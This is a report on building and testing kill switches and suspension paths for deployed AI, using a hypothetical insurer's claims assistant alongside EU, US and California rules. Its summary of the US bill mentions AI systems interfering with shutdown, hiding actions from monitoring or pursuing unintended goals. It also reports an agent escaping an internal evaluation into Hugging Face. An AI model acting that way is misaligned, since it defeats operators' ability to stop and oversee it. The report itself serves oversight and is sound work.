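# Tested suspension paths for deployed AI systems

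## What is a suspension path, and what does it have to stop?

A suspension path is everything an operator needs to halt, restrict or roll back an AI system that is already serving users: the switch, the people with authority to use it, and the fallback that serves users once the system is off. The switch alone is popularly called a kill switch. Refineries and chemical plants widely use kill switches in the form of safety systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the idea to AI. It defines a kill switch as something that lets an organisation quickly shut down processes that it believes are contributing to an ongoing harmful event.

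The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, distinguishes an AI system from the model inside it. For example, GPT-5 is a model that processes text, images and audio, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Deployment means making such a system available for its intended use. Because users deal with the system, an operator must be able to stop the system.

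### One request, from question to letter

Suppose an insurer runs a claims assistant. Both the insurer and the figures are invented. At peak the assistant handles a total of 40 requests a second across three regions. Its servers re-read their settings every 30 seconds. At night it summarises long claims files from a batch queue (a list of saved-up jobs). One of its tools sends letters to customers. The insurer built the assistant itself, around a language model it rents from another company.

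When a customer asks on an insurer's website why a claim for water damage is still unpaid, the question goes to the application, the software behind the website. The application checks who the customer is and assembles the text that the model will receive. That text starts with a prompt template, which is a set of instructions the insurer's staff wrote in advance, such as to be polite, quote the policy and never promise a payment date. Next come documents that a search step, the retriever, finds in the insurer's files, here the policy wording and the notes on the claim. The text then goes to a gateway, a service that sits between applications and models and forwards each request to a particular model version. The model produces an answer, which a guardrail, a filter on text going in or coming out, may block. If the output includes an instruction to send a letter, another piece of ordinary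 software sends it.

*Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (Prasad, 2026) describes the platform behind Salesforce's AI agents, which handles about 722,000 model calls on an average day across 21 regions. One user request there can set off three to five model calls. One model helps search the knowledge base, another classifies what the customer wants, and a third writes the reply. If the insurer's assistant worked the same way, its 40 requests a second would become 120 to 200 model calls a second at the gateway, and a stop that caught only the calls to the writing model would leave the others running. After office hours, Salesforce's load shifts from conversations to batch jobs that analyse code.

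Each of these parts can change while the others stay the same. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) counts prompt templates and routing rules among the things a deployed system depends on, along with the document collection, the model that indexes it and the policy for searching it. According to *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026), operators can audit and update guardrails without changing the underlying model, and can add tools or swap document sources without retraining. A fault can therefore enter the insurer's assistant even when nobody has touched the model. For example, an employee might load last year's policy wording into the search index. The assistant would then fluently quote the wrong terms to everybody, and the fix would be to remove the documents.

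In the opposite case, the model changes while the insurer's own software stays the same. *Your AI Feature Needs a Kill Switch That Isn't a Deploy* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, notes that a supplier can change a model without changing its name, so reinstalling last week's code does not bring back last week's behaviour. The blog is one engineer's and offers no measurements, but the point follows directly from how the software and the model fit together. It matters for anyone whose emergency plan is to restore the old version.

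Tools complicate suspension because their effects leave the computer. Turning off the model does not stop a letter that is already on its way. Work in progress includes requests, queued jobs and tool actions that had already begun when someone ordered the stop. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing groups of AI agents, compares what happens in common agent-building toolkits when an operator cancels a run. In LangGraph 1.2.16, cancelling stops the worker process, but a tool call may already have started. In version 0.24.0 of OpenAI's Agents SDK, cancelling stops asynchronous tools (those that can pause partway) at their next pause, but does not stop synchronous ones. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel 1.45.0, agents that have already received messages carry on. The paper proposes its own containment method, so the comparison is hardly neutral, but anyone can check its claims against the named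 versions.

The insurer's night queue poses the same problem more slowly. If the switch only hides the chat window at five in the afternoon, the queue will start sending claims files to the model a few hours later. tianpan.co advises a separate switch, with its own fallback, for each operation, because chat, background summaries and search share infrastructure but fail independently. A stop's scope is the set of users, regions, functions or models it affects. Its coverage is the share of targeted requests it keeps from reaching the system. A stop that targets the whole assistant but misses the queue has a wide scope and poor coverage, and the person who ordered it may not find out until morning that the queue kept running.

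### From slowing down to switching off for good

Full shutdown is the bluntest of several responses. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early attempt to classify them for developers of the most advanced models, sorts the options into limits on who may use a model, how often, with which capabilities and for which purposes, with shutdown as the last resort. A similar ladder appears in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. Five responses cover most of the range. At the insurer they would look like this:

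| Response | What changes | What carries on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Throttle | The gateway accepts at most 10 requests a second | Every function, for fewer people |
| Remove one capability | The letter tool goes off | Chat and the night queue |
| Roll back | Last week's instructions, documents and model version return | Every function, on older parts |
| Suspend | No request reaches the assistant until further notice | The fallback, perhaps claims staff on the telephone |
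| Withdraw for good | The insurer retires the assistant | The fallback, permanently |

The order is rough. A rollback that touches every customer may disturb more people than a suspension in one region.

Throttling suits harms that depend on volume. *Deployment Corrections* describes a scenario in which a company raises its cap on prompts per hour, which makes autonomous agents practical, and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old cap for everyone except customers it has cleared in advance, such as emergency services. This works because the high rate made the misuse possible. If the insurer's assistant is quoting the wrong policy, a cap of 10 requests a second does not correct its answers.

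Removing one capability disrupts customers less, but the operator has to know which capability is at fault. Besides removing tools, *Deployment Corrections* mentions filtering outputs, shortening the context window (how much text a model can take into account at once) and limiting a model's freedom to carry out tasks by itself.

Rolling back means returning a live system to an earlier version. The earlier version may have the same fault, and *Deployment Corrections* says the developer may have to withdraw previous versions too if it is unclear whether reverting would help. Rolling back also does not undo what the newer version has already done. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), which uses "rollback" for a single agent's run, defines it as returning the agent to an earlier checkpoint and having the system carry out a compensating action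 for every outside effect that has already happened. For the insurer, that would mean sending a second letter to correct the first.

A suspension is meant to be temporary. In the playbook to its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST, the US standards agency, notes that operators may need to bypass or deactivate a model, some components or the entire system, temporarily or permanently. It also advises them to set criteria for putting updated components back into service, which is easy to forget during an incident. The operator's goal is a safe state, in which the stopped system does no further harm. An assistant whose letters still go out after its chat is turned off is not in a safe state.

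Permanent withdrawal raises the question of whether to keep the evidence. *Deployment Corrections* describes decommissioning as a step that can include destroying the data and systems associated with a model. NIST advises operators to preserve material for forensic, regulatory and legal review, and the American bill would require a company under a government stop order to keep the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and its telemetry. If the assistant has harmed customers, preserving this material is clearly better than destroying it, at least until the investigation is over.

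What the insurer's staff would call withdrawing the assistant is closer to a "recall" under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, "recall" covers taking a system out of service or disabling its use, while "withdrawal" means keeping a system in the supply chain from being available on the market.

Two kinds of switch can carry out these responses. One is a feature flag, a setting that running software reads to turn a function on or off without installing new code. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, notes that many systems keep a few flags permanently as kill switches, and recalls an online retailer that could turn off non-critical features just before a busy product launch.

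A traffic switch works further out, in a gateway or load balancer, and controls which version or service receives each request. In the Kubernetes Gateway API's *HTTP traffic splitting*, for example, an operator gives each version a weight. Weights of 90 and 10 split the traffic nine to one, and a version with a weight of 0 gets no traffic. AWS's *GetRoutingControlState* describes a simpler switch that is either on or off.

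Either way, the effect is rarely instant. Propagation time is the interval between operating a switch and every server acting on it. The insurer's servers re-read their flags every 30 seconds, so up to 1,200 requests can arrive between readings at peak.

### Who has to be convinced

The AI Act's definitions also name the main parties. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Putting into service includes supply for one's own use, so the insurer, which built the assistant and runs it, is both provider and deployer. The company that rents out the language model is also a provider, but of the model. The regulator is the market surveillance authority, a national body with powers to check and act. An auditor, internal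 or external, examines measures that other people designed and operate.

Not all of these parties control the same switches. Feldgoise and colleagues describe kill switches at several levels, from chips and data centres to networks and software, and note that the technology's developer may not own the switch at a given level. The insurer cannot turn off the model it rents, but it can stop sending requests, and the supplier can refuse to answer them. If the supplier acts first, the insurer's customers lose the assistant whether or not the insurer has a fallback ready.

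In compliance work, a control is a measure that is meant to reduce a stated risk and whose operation someone else can check. Financial auditors have the most settled account of how to check one. *AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditing companies' internal control over financial reporting, separates tests of a control's design from tests of its operation. To test design, the auditor asks whether the control would meet its objective if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as prescribed. To test operation, the auditor asks whether the control runs as designed and whether the person running it has that authority and competence.

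Suppose the insurer writes its risk down as "the assistant sends customers false decisions on their claims". A flag that hides the chat window but leaves the letter tool on fails on design, however reliably it works. A flag that turns off the letter tool may pass on design and still fail in operation if the only employee with permission to change it has left. Under NIST's glossary definition of *security control assessment*, an information security term, assessors also check whether the control produces the desired outcome, which here means that the letters stop.

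The PCAOB also ranks ways of testing a control by how much evidence they give. Asking staff gives the least, followed by watching the company at work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. The ranking is sensible to borrow, though the board wrote it for accounts, where many controls run every day or month and leave records to sample. An emergency stop may go years without use and so may leave few records. Performing it again means deliberately using the suspension path on the live system while real customers depend on it.

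The insurer's engineers may be certain that they can stop the assistant. But an auditor or regulator cannot rely on their certainty, and a diagram of the switch shows only how it is meant to work. What would show an outsider that the insurer can stop the whole assistant, including all 40 requests a second across all three regions, the night queue and the letters?

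## Which rules require an operator to be able to stop an AI system?

In early December 2026, the insurer could probably run its claims assistant with no working off switch without breaking any AI law. The EU has passed a law requiring some AI systems to have a stop function, but that requirement does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, a federal bill and recommendations to California's legislature would go further, though only for the largest developers. Financial regulators' rules for an insurer's computer systems apply regardless of what happens to the AI rules.

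### The stop button in the AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their uses, which Annex III lists. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a guide from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives examples including employment, education, law enforcement, migration, access to essential services and the administration of justice. Other systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, which include those on medical devices.

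The insurer's assistant probably falls outside both lists. Annex III covers insurance only for risk assessment and pricing of life and health policies, and the assistant answers questions about water damage. Suppose the insurer also built and uses an AI system that prices health policies. It is then both provider and deployer of a high-risk system.

Under the current wording of the European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, a provider must supply a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The procedure must bring the system to a halt in a safe state. The EU AI Act does not define a safe state, but the pricing system would clearly not be in one if it stopped halfway through a repricing run and left some customers on new prices and others on old ones.

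The "stop button" duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build the measures into the system, or identify them and leave the deployer to put them in place. A separate item in the same list covers ignoring or reversing an individual output, which suggests that telling staff to disregard odd-looking prices would not satisfy the stop-button duty, at least for a system that sets prices by itself.

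Article 14 does not require anyone to test the stop function, but Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before launch to ensure that they meet the requirements in the same section of the Act, including those in Article 14. A careful provider would therefore test the stop function at least once. Neither article requires anyone to test it again on the live system, even after a year of changes to the surrounding software.

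The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system breaches the Act. The provider must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes at once and inform the authorities. A breach is enough to trigger the duty to act, even if nobody has been harmed. Missing paperwork would count, though a provider would normally fix that and leave the system running.

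How easily a provider can disable a system depends on where the system runs. The insurer hosts its own pricing system and can turn it off centrally. A company that sells software to run on customers' machines may have no way to disable it remotely, and Article 20 does not require the company to build one.

Deployers have their own duty to stop under the European Commission's *Article 26*. A deployer that suspects a high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff follow the system's instructions, must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority "without undue delay" and suspend its use of the system. On a close reading, "without undue delay" applies to informing them, not to the suspension, but a deployer that reported a danger and kept using the system would have a hard time defending itself.

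A possible risk is enough to trigger this duty, even if no customer of the insurer has been injured. But the duty concerns only use in line with the instructions, so it does not clearly apply if staff feed the pricing system data it was never meant to handle. If a financial institution complies with the governance rules in financial-services law, the Act treats it as having met the monitoring duty in the same paragraph, but the wording leaves open whether this extends to suspension.

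Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Financial auditors look for much the same in whoever operates a control, so an insurer that keeps a current list of who may stop its pricing system, and trains them, has evidence for both Article 26 and the audit.

### When the duties start

Articles 14, 20 and 26 all belong to the part of the Act that the EU has just postponed. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, sets two new dates:

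- **2 December 2027** for the uses in Annex III, including the insurer's health pricing. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- **2 August 2028** for products under the laws in Annex I. The original date was 2 August 2027.

The regulation was published on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first of the original dates. According to its preamble, the dates changed because technical standards were late and national authorities and conformity assessment (the checks a system must pass before sale) had been set up slowly.

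For factory machinery, the Omnibus moves the EU's machinery law out of the main Annex I list and directs the Commission to add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

A less noticed exemption may matter more than the delay. It covers any high-risk system already on the market or in service when the rules start to apply to it, unless the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the insurer puts its pricing system into service in November 2027, the system may never be required to have a stop button.

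How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change in design. These systems change constantly, so if regulators treat a replacement model as a significant change, many exemptions will be short. If they look only at the system's overall structure, some could last for years.

### What authorities can order already

The EU did not postpone its authorities' powers. Article 79, on AI systems that present a risk, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. According to the European Commission's *Article 79*, a market surveillance authority with sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it against the Act. If the system fails, the authority must require the operator to bring it into compliance, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

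The authority sets the deadline, which is at most 15 working days, or less where product law sets a shorter limit. If the operator does not take adequate action by then, the authority must take provisional measures to restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the system in its own country. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaches one of the Act's outright bans.

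Fifteen working days is three weeks, which may be reasonable for a dispute about documentation but is too slow for an emergency stop. The authority may set a much shorter deadline, but the article does not require it to.

For now, the larger limit is that an order under Article 79 requires a finding that the system breaches the Act, and most of the rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the rules that authorities have been able to enforce since August 2026: those on general-purpose models, prohibited practices, transparency and AI literacy. An authority could use Article 79 today against an image generator built to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which the EU has banned since 2 December 2026. It would have far fewer grounds to act against the insurer's pricing system. Some countries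 may also have no authority in place to act, since several member states had yet to appoint authorities for certain AI systems when the Future of Privacy Forum published its guide.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the responsible authority for some systems. The Omnibus extends its remit to AI in the largest online platforms and to systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, makes the underlying general-purpose model. A chatbot from a model developer would normally fall under the AI Office. The insurer rents its model, so its assistant stays under the national authority. The AI Office has all the enforcement powers of a national authority and can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that ignores an order to take corrective action.

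The European Commission's *Article 93* separately allows the Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, where necessary and appropriate. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93* gives a start date of 2 August 2026. Although the Act calls this a request, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" before a request is made. If a provider of one of the most capable models offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding instead.

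The Commission's power works much better on some models than on others, because a company can stop serving a model it hosts but cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The American bill concerns a much smaller group of companies and much larger harms. It would not impose its main duty directly. Instead, it would give the Secretary of Homeland Security 90 days to issue rules that require covered companies to maintain four technical capabilities, as set out in the text that the U.S. House of Representatives has published. A company would have to be able to:

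- stop inference, meaning stop the model from producing outputs
- terminate users' access
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as risky
- shut the technology down.

The bill does not explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference. The drafters may have meant shutdown to include the jobs and tools that run around the model, which would matter a great deal for agents, but the text leaves that for the rules to settle.

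The US AI Kill Switch Act includes throttling AI systems and disabling individual capabilities only among the measures that the Secretary must *consider* requiring. Press accounts suggest a firmer duty. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), a press release from the bill's sponsor, Congressman Ted Lieu, describes a duty to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut" AI systems down. Anadolu's explainer, *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, lists reducing computing power and disabling individual capabilities among the things companies would have to be able to do. The Secretary must also consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version, which is the closest the bill comes to requiring a fallback. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

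Coverage depends on two thresholds. Developing the system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. The company must offer the system to others, for example through a hosted service, and it and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The insurer would be far below the revenue threshold, though the company that rents it the model might exceed it. A developer in its first year of sales would not be covered, however powerful its model, unless the Secretary used the annual power to revise the definitions.

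The government could order a stop only after a "covered incident". Most of the definition concerns loss of control, in which a system interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, hides its abilities or actions from monitoring, or pursues goals its developer or operator did not intend. It also covers unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. If an assistant sent thousands of customers false decisions on their claims, the incident would very likely not qualify.

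Incidents during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) or other structured testing do not count either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that this might exclude the incident behind the bill. Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began in an internal evaluation of an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agent got out of that environment. It would be better to settle the point in the bill's text.

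The bill does not expressly require companies to test the shutdown capability. Companies must "maintain" it, which presumably means it should work. The Secretary could add tests through the rules or through the voluntary standards the department would have to publish within 180 days. As drafted, though, the bill might let a company formally comply with a switch that nobody has ever used.

The penalties make this gap worse. A violation can cost up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day under the emergency provisions. But a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Under a literal reading, a company whose switch failed on the day of an emergency order could repair it within 30 days and owe nothing. Because the 30 days start at discovery, a company that found a defect in a drill would have a deadline to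 fix it, while a company that ran no drills could leave the same defect in place with no deadline. A court might reject the literal reading for emergency orders, but an amendment requiring periodic tests would remove most of the problem.

The bill also sets no deadline for the stop itself, so any deadline would have to come from the order. After an order, a company must act "as soon as practicable" to preserve evidence, notify users and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. The Secretary would then verify compliance.

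The bill is not law; on 26 November 2026 it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January, after which supporters would have to reintroduce it. House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November, so he will help set the agenda of the new Democratic House. In the meantime, the federal government has other powers it can use. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) mentions the export controls that blocked Anthropic's models in June.

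A second federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Shutdown is not on that list, but a state rule that relied on auditors to check a shutdown capability might still conflict with this version of the bill. Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would keep state laws that protect people more strongly.

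### California and Britain

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. The state later passed a narrower law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they approach specified high-risk situations.

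In the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had attacked governments, banks and private companies, Governor Newsom of California issued an executive order convening four outside experts. One question in the order was how companies and the state could make sure that someone can shut down a dangerous model before it does more harm. The state's Government Operations Agency published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. According to the Governor's accompanying summary, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The news organisation CalMatters reports that this power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system themselves.

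One recommendation goes further than anything in the EU law or the federal bill by requiring developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency. Legislators would still have to decide what counts as a demonstration. A single test in front of an auditor before launch would show much less than regular drills on the live system, because much of what can go wrong with a stop appears only under real traffic. California already has some of what it would need to check these demonstrations. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

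The report is not legally binding. Legislators could not introduce bills to carry it out until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December, so there was no bill text in early December. The politics look favourable, since Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". But the report deals only with catastrophic risk, which existing state law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A bill that followed the report closely would not cover the insurer.

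In Britain, members of both houses of Parliament have proposed emergency powers as amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, published by ControlAI, a campaign group that backs stricter AI regulation, describes a proposal to let regulations give a government minister "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that the data centres use or deploy. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports a similar proposal from Lord Tim Clement-Jones.

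Shutting down a data centre is a crude way to stop an AI system, because the facility may also host hospital records or payroll, and the system may be running elsewhere. The insurer's assistant runs in three regions, so it would keep running if one region went offline.

### Voluntary standards, and a comparison

Voluntary guidance reaches more operators than these laws and proposals because it has no thresholds. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework applies to any organisation that adopts it. Its advice on bypassing or deactivating a system, and on deciding in advance when to bring it back, fits the insurer's claims assistant as well as a frontier model. An auditor could hold the insurer to that advice if the insurer had adopted it as policy. Otherwise, a regulator who wanted the assistant stopped would have little AI-specific text to cite.

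The EU's technical standards may eventually matter more than the wording of Article 14. They turn broad duties into technical solutions, and delays in preparing them were one reason for the postponement. Most providers will probably follow a procedure for testing a stop if the standard on human oversight includes one, but many will not test their stop if the standard requires only that it exists.

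| Instrument and status | Who is bound | What they must be able to stop | Is a test required? | Is there a time limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 14. Applies from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Providers of high-risk systems | The system, which must halt in a safe state | Only the general testing before launch in Article 9 | No |
| AI Act, Article 20. Same dates | Providers of high-risk systems | A system that breaches the Act | No | Corrective action "immediately" |
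| AI Act, Article 26(5). Same dates | Deployers of high-risk systems | Their own use of a system that may present a risk | No | "Without undue delay" for informing others; none for suspension |
| AI Act, Article 79. In force since 2 August 2026 | Operators of systems that an authority finds risky and in breach | Availability or use of the system | No | At most 15 working days |
| AI Act, Article 93. In force since 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models | Availability of the model | No | No |
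| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. Bill in committee | Companies above the $100 million computing and $500 million revenue thresholds | Inference, user access, individual accounts, the whole system | No | None for the stop; confirmation "as soon as practicable" |
| California's *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Recommendations only | Developers of large AI systems, if legislators act | Their models | Yes, a demonstration | "Immediate" shutdown on a state order |
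| NIST AI Risk Management Framework. Voluntary | Nobody, unless an organisation adopts it | A model, its components or the whole system | No | No |

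## How do feature flags and traffic switches stop a system?

A customer's question passes through several programs on its way to the insurer's rented model, and an operator can put a switch in any of them. A feature flag works inside the application. A traffic switch works in the load balancer in front of the application or in the gateway behind it. Operators also have cruder, lower-level controls, such as deleting the key that lets the insurer use the model. Each control stops some kinds of work and misses others, so an operator will usually need more than one.

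### Inside a feature flag

The flag can be as simple as a setting named `assistant_enabled` with the value true or false. A central store holds it, usually a service with a web page where authorised staff can change the value. According to LaunchDarkly, which sells one such service, a small library inside the application connects to the flag service at startup, downloads the current values and keeps a copy in memory. The application then reads its own copy, which is fast enough to do before every call to the model.

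Servers update their copies of the flag values by streaming or polling. With streaming, each server holds a connection open and the flag service sends changes over it. With polling, each server requests the latest values at regular intervals. LaunchDarkly streams by default and advises against polling unless a program cannot keep a connection open, as with a mobile app on a limited data plan. The AWS AppConfig Agent, a helper program that fetches settings for applications, polls every 45 seconds unless the operator changes the interval.

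The insurer's servers poll every 30 seconds, so at the peak rate of 40 requests a second, up to 1,200 requests can get through if every server read its flags just before the change. Servers normally poll at different moments, so the average wait is about 15 seconds and about 600 requests get through. Polling every five seconds would cut that to about 100. Reinstalling an older version of the software is far slower, taking 20 to 40 minutes from the first alert to recovery, according to tianpan.co. At 40 requests a second, 48,000 requests arrive in 20 minutes.

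The whole mechanism fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
# In the background, on every server
every 30 seconds:
    answer = ask_flag_service()
    if answer arrived:
        saved = answer
        last_contact = now

# Before every model call, and again before every letter
function allowed(task):
    if saved has no value for task:
        return DEFAULT[task]
    if now - last_contact > MAX_AGE:
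        return saved[task] and DEFAULT[task]   # an old "off" stays off
    return saved[task]

if allowed("chat"):
    reply = call_model(text)
else:
    reply = fallback(text)
```

The application checks the flag before every model call because one question can set off several calls, as it does on Salesforce's platform. If it checked only when the question arrived, every question already in progress would run to its end. The check just before a letter goes out catches instructions the model wrote before the stop. Neither check interrupts a reply the model is already writing, but the application can do so by also checking the flag as the text arrives.

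### When the flag service is down

According to LaunchDarkly's support pages, servers that are already running when the service fails keep using the last values they received. Only servers that start during the outage use the default values in the pseudocode. LaunchDarkly's in-memory copy of the flag values never expires, so the insurer would have to add the age limit itself.

OpenFeature's *Flag Evaluation API*, a standard that works with any vendor's flags, requires programmers to supply a default each time they check a flag. The library must return that default after any failure and must never crash the application. This is sensible for ordinary features, but for an emergency stop, the effect of the default depends on how the programmer named the flag. When a check fails, a default of false turns the assistant off if the flag is `assistant_enabled` but keeps it running if the flag is `assistant_killed`.

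OpenFeature also discourages libraries from logging during these checks, because the checks run so often that the messages could flood the logs. A mistyped flag name would return the default every time, and the error might not appear in the logs unless the developers add their own logging. If that default keeps the assistant on, the switch on the insurer's web page would not turn it off.

When a server cannot get a current flag value, it must either keep the assistant on or turn it off. Suppose the flag service is down for one day a year and the insurer needs an emergency stop twice a year. If outages and emergencies are independent, they will coincide about once in 180 years. Turning the assistant off in every outage would then lose a day of service each year for very little protection.

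That argument assumes the two are unrelated, but a large cloud failure can break the flag service, the insurer's monitoring and its document search on the same day, and engineers restart many servers on such days. LaunchDarkly's *What happened, what we learned, and how we're improving* describes an AWS outage that spread to the flag service on 20 October 2025. Until late morning Pacific time, affected customers in the United States could not log in to change their flags, so they could not have operated the switch. A further failure then pushed connection errors on customers' servers to about 99% worldwide, and streaming in the United States did not fully recover until just after midnight. Customers could have operated the switch that afternoon, but most servers that relied on streaming would not have received the change.

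A default of "on" can also undo a stop that worked. Suppose the insurer's staff turn the assistant off at two o'clock, the flag service fails at three, and a server restarts ten minutes later. The server has no saved copy of the flag, so it uses the default and turns the assistant back on for customers. LaunchDarkly offers an optional permanent store for flag values, and AWS's agent can keep a backup on disk. The disk backup helps a server that restarts, but a new server needs a store shared with the other servers.

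"Off" is the right default for actions that can't be undone and for work that can wait, such as the insurer's letter tool and night queue, where a needless stop delays work by a night. The default should be "on" where losing the system would do more harm than running it without a switch for a few hours. This is probably true of a model that screens payments for fraud and has no backup. Chat falls in between. With a default of "off" and an age limit of one hour, chat servers that are already running keep working through a short outage and switch to the fallback in a long one. *Fallback Behavior for AI Feature Flags*, from another flag vendor, FeatBit, recommends deciding the safest acceptable behaviour for each flag before more users get the feature.

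A default of "off" also makes broken connections visible. LaunchDarkly (2026) reported that some servers that tried to connect during an incident on 10 July 2026 stopped trying. Their logs contained messages such as "giving up permanently", and they might receive no flag changes until somebody restarted them. If such a server had just started and its default was "off", its customers would have lost the assistant and someone would have noticed within minutes. With a default of "on", the server would have looked healthy, and a stop ordered a week later would not have reached it.

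### Work that never reads the flag

Even a flag that reaches every server stops only the software that checks it. Suppose the insurer's engineers put the check in the web application, where they build most new features, but the fraud investigation team has written its own tool that calls the supplier's model directly with its own key. Switching the flag would not stop that tool.

| Work | Route | Does the flag in the web application stop it? |
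| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | Website, web application, gateway, model | Yes, once every server has the new value |
| Night queue | Job scheduler, worker program, gateway, model | No, because the worker program does not run the web application's code |
| Letters | Model output, letter software, post | Only letters that later chats would have caused; those already waiting still go out |
| Second team's tool | The tool, then straight to the supplier | No |

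The flag's coverage therefore depends on the time of day. It might stop almost all model calls at 2 p.m., when nearly all of them come from chat, but almost none at 2 a.m., when the queue makes most of them. An engineer who tested the flag once in the afternoon and saw model calls fall would reasonably think it worked.

The insurer should add a check to the worker program and the letter software. But then every new program needs its own check, and the stop won't work on any program whose developers forgot to add one. The alternative is to put a switch at a point that all the work has to pass through.

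### Switches in the path of the traffic

The obvious place to stop the system is the gateway, where an operator can add a rule that refuses calls to the assistant's model. The rule blocks calls from both chat and the night queue without any change to their code. The applications need to respond to a refusal by switching to the fallback, because one that treats it as a temporary fault may retry many times.

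Some companies now sell traffic switches for AI agents. MuleSoft, whose gateway software connects companies' systems, says its Agent Kill Switch includes a hard stop that immediately blocks an agent from reaching the model or other agents. It says the product can also stop a single request. These are the vendor's own claims, but putting the block in the gateway makes sense because it then does not rely on the agent's own code.

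The second team's tool still bypasses the gateway. The insurer would have to make the gateway the only way to reach the supplier. It could keep the supplier's key only in the gateway and have the firewall block all other direct connections to the supplier. This is more work than adding a flag, and the fraud team may object. But it would let the insurer claim that one rule stops every model call, and an outsider could check that claim by trying to get around the gateway.

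A load balancer spreads incoming requests over an application's servers. To turn off the AI version, operators set its weight to 0 and send all requests to a version without AI. Some load balancers keep each customer on the same servers for a set period so that sessions aren't interrupted, and AWS lets operators do this for whole groups of servers. Before relying on weights, the insurer should find out whether changing them also moves customers who are already in a session.

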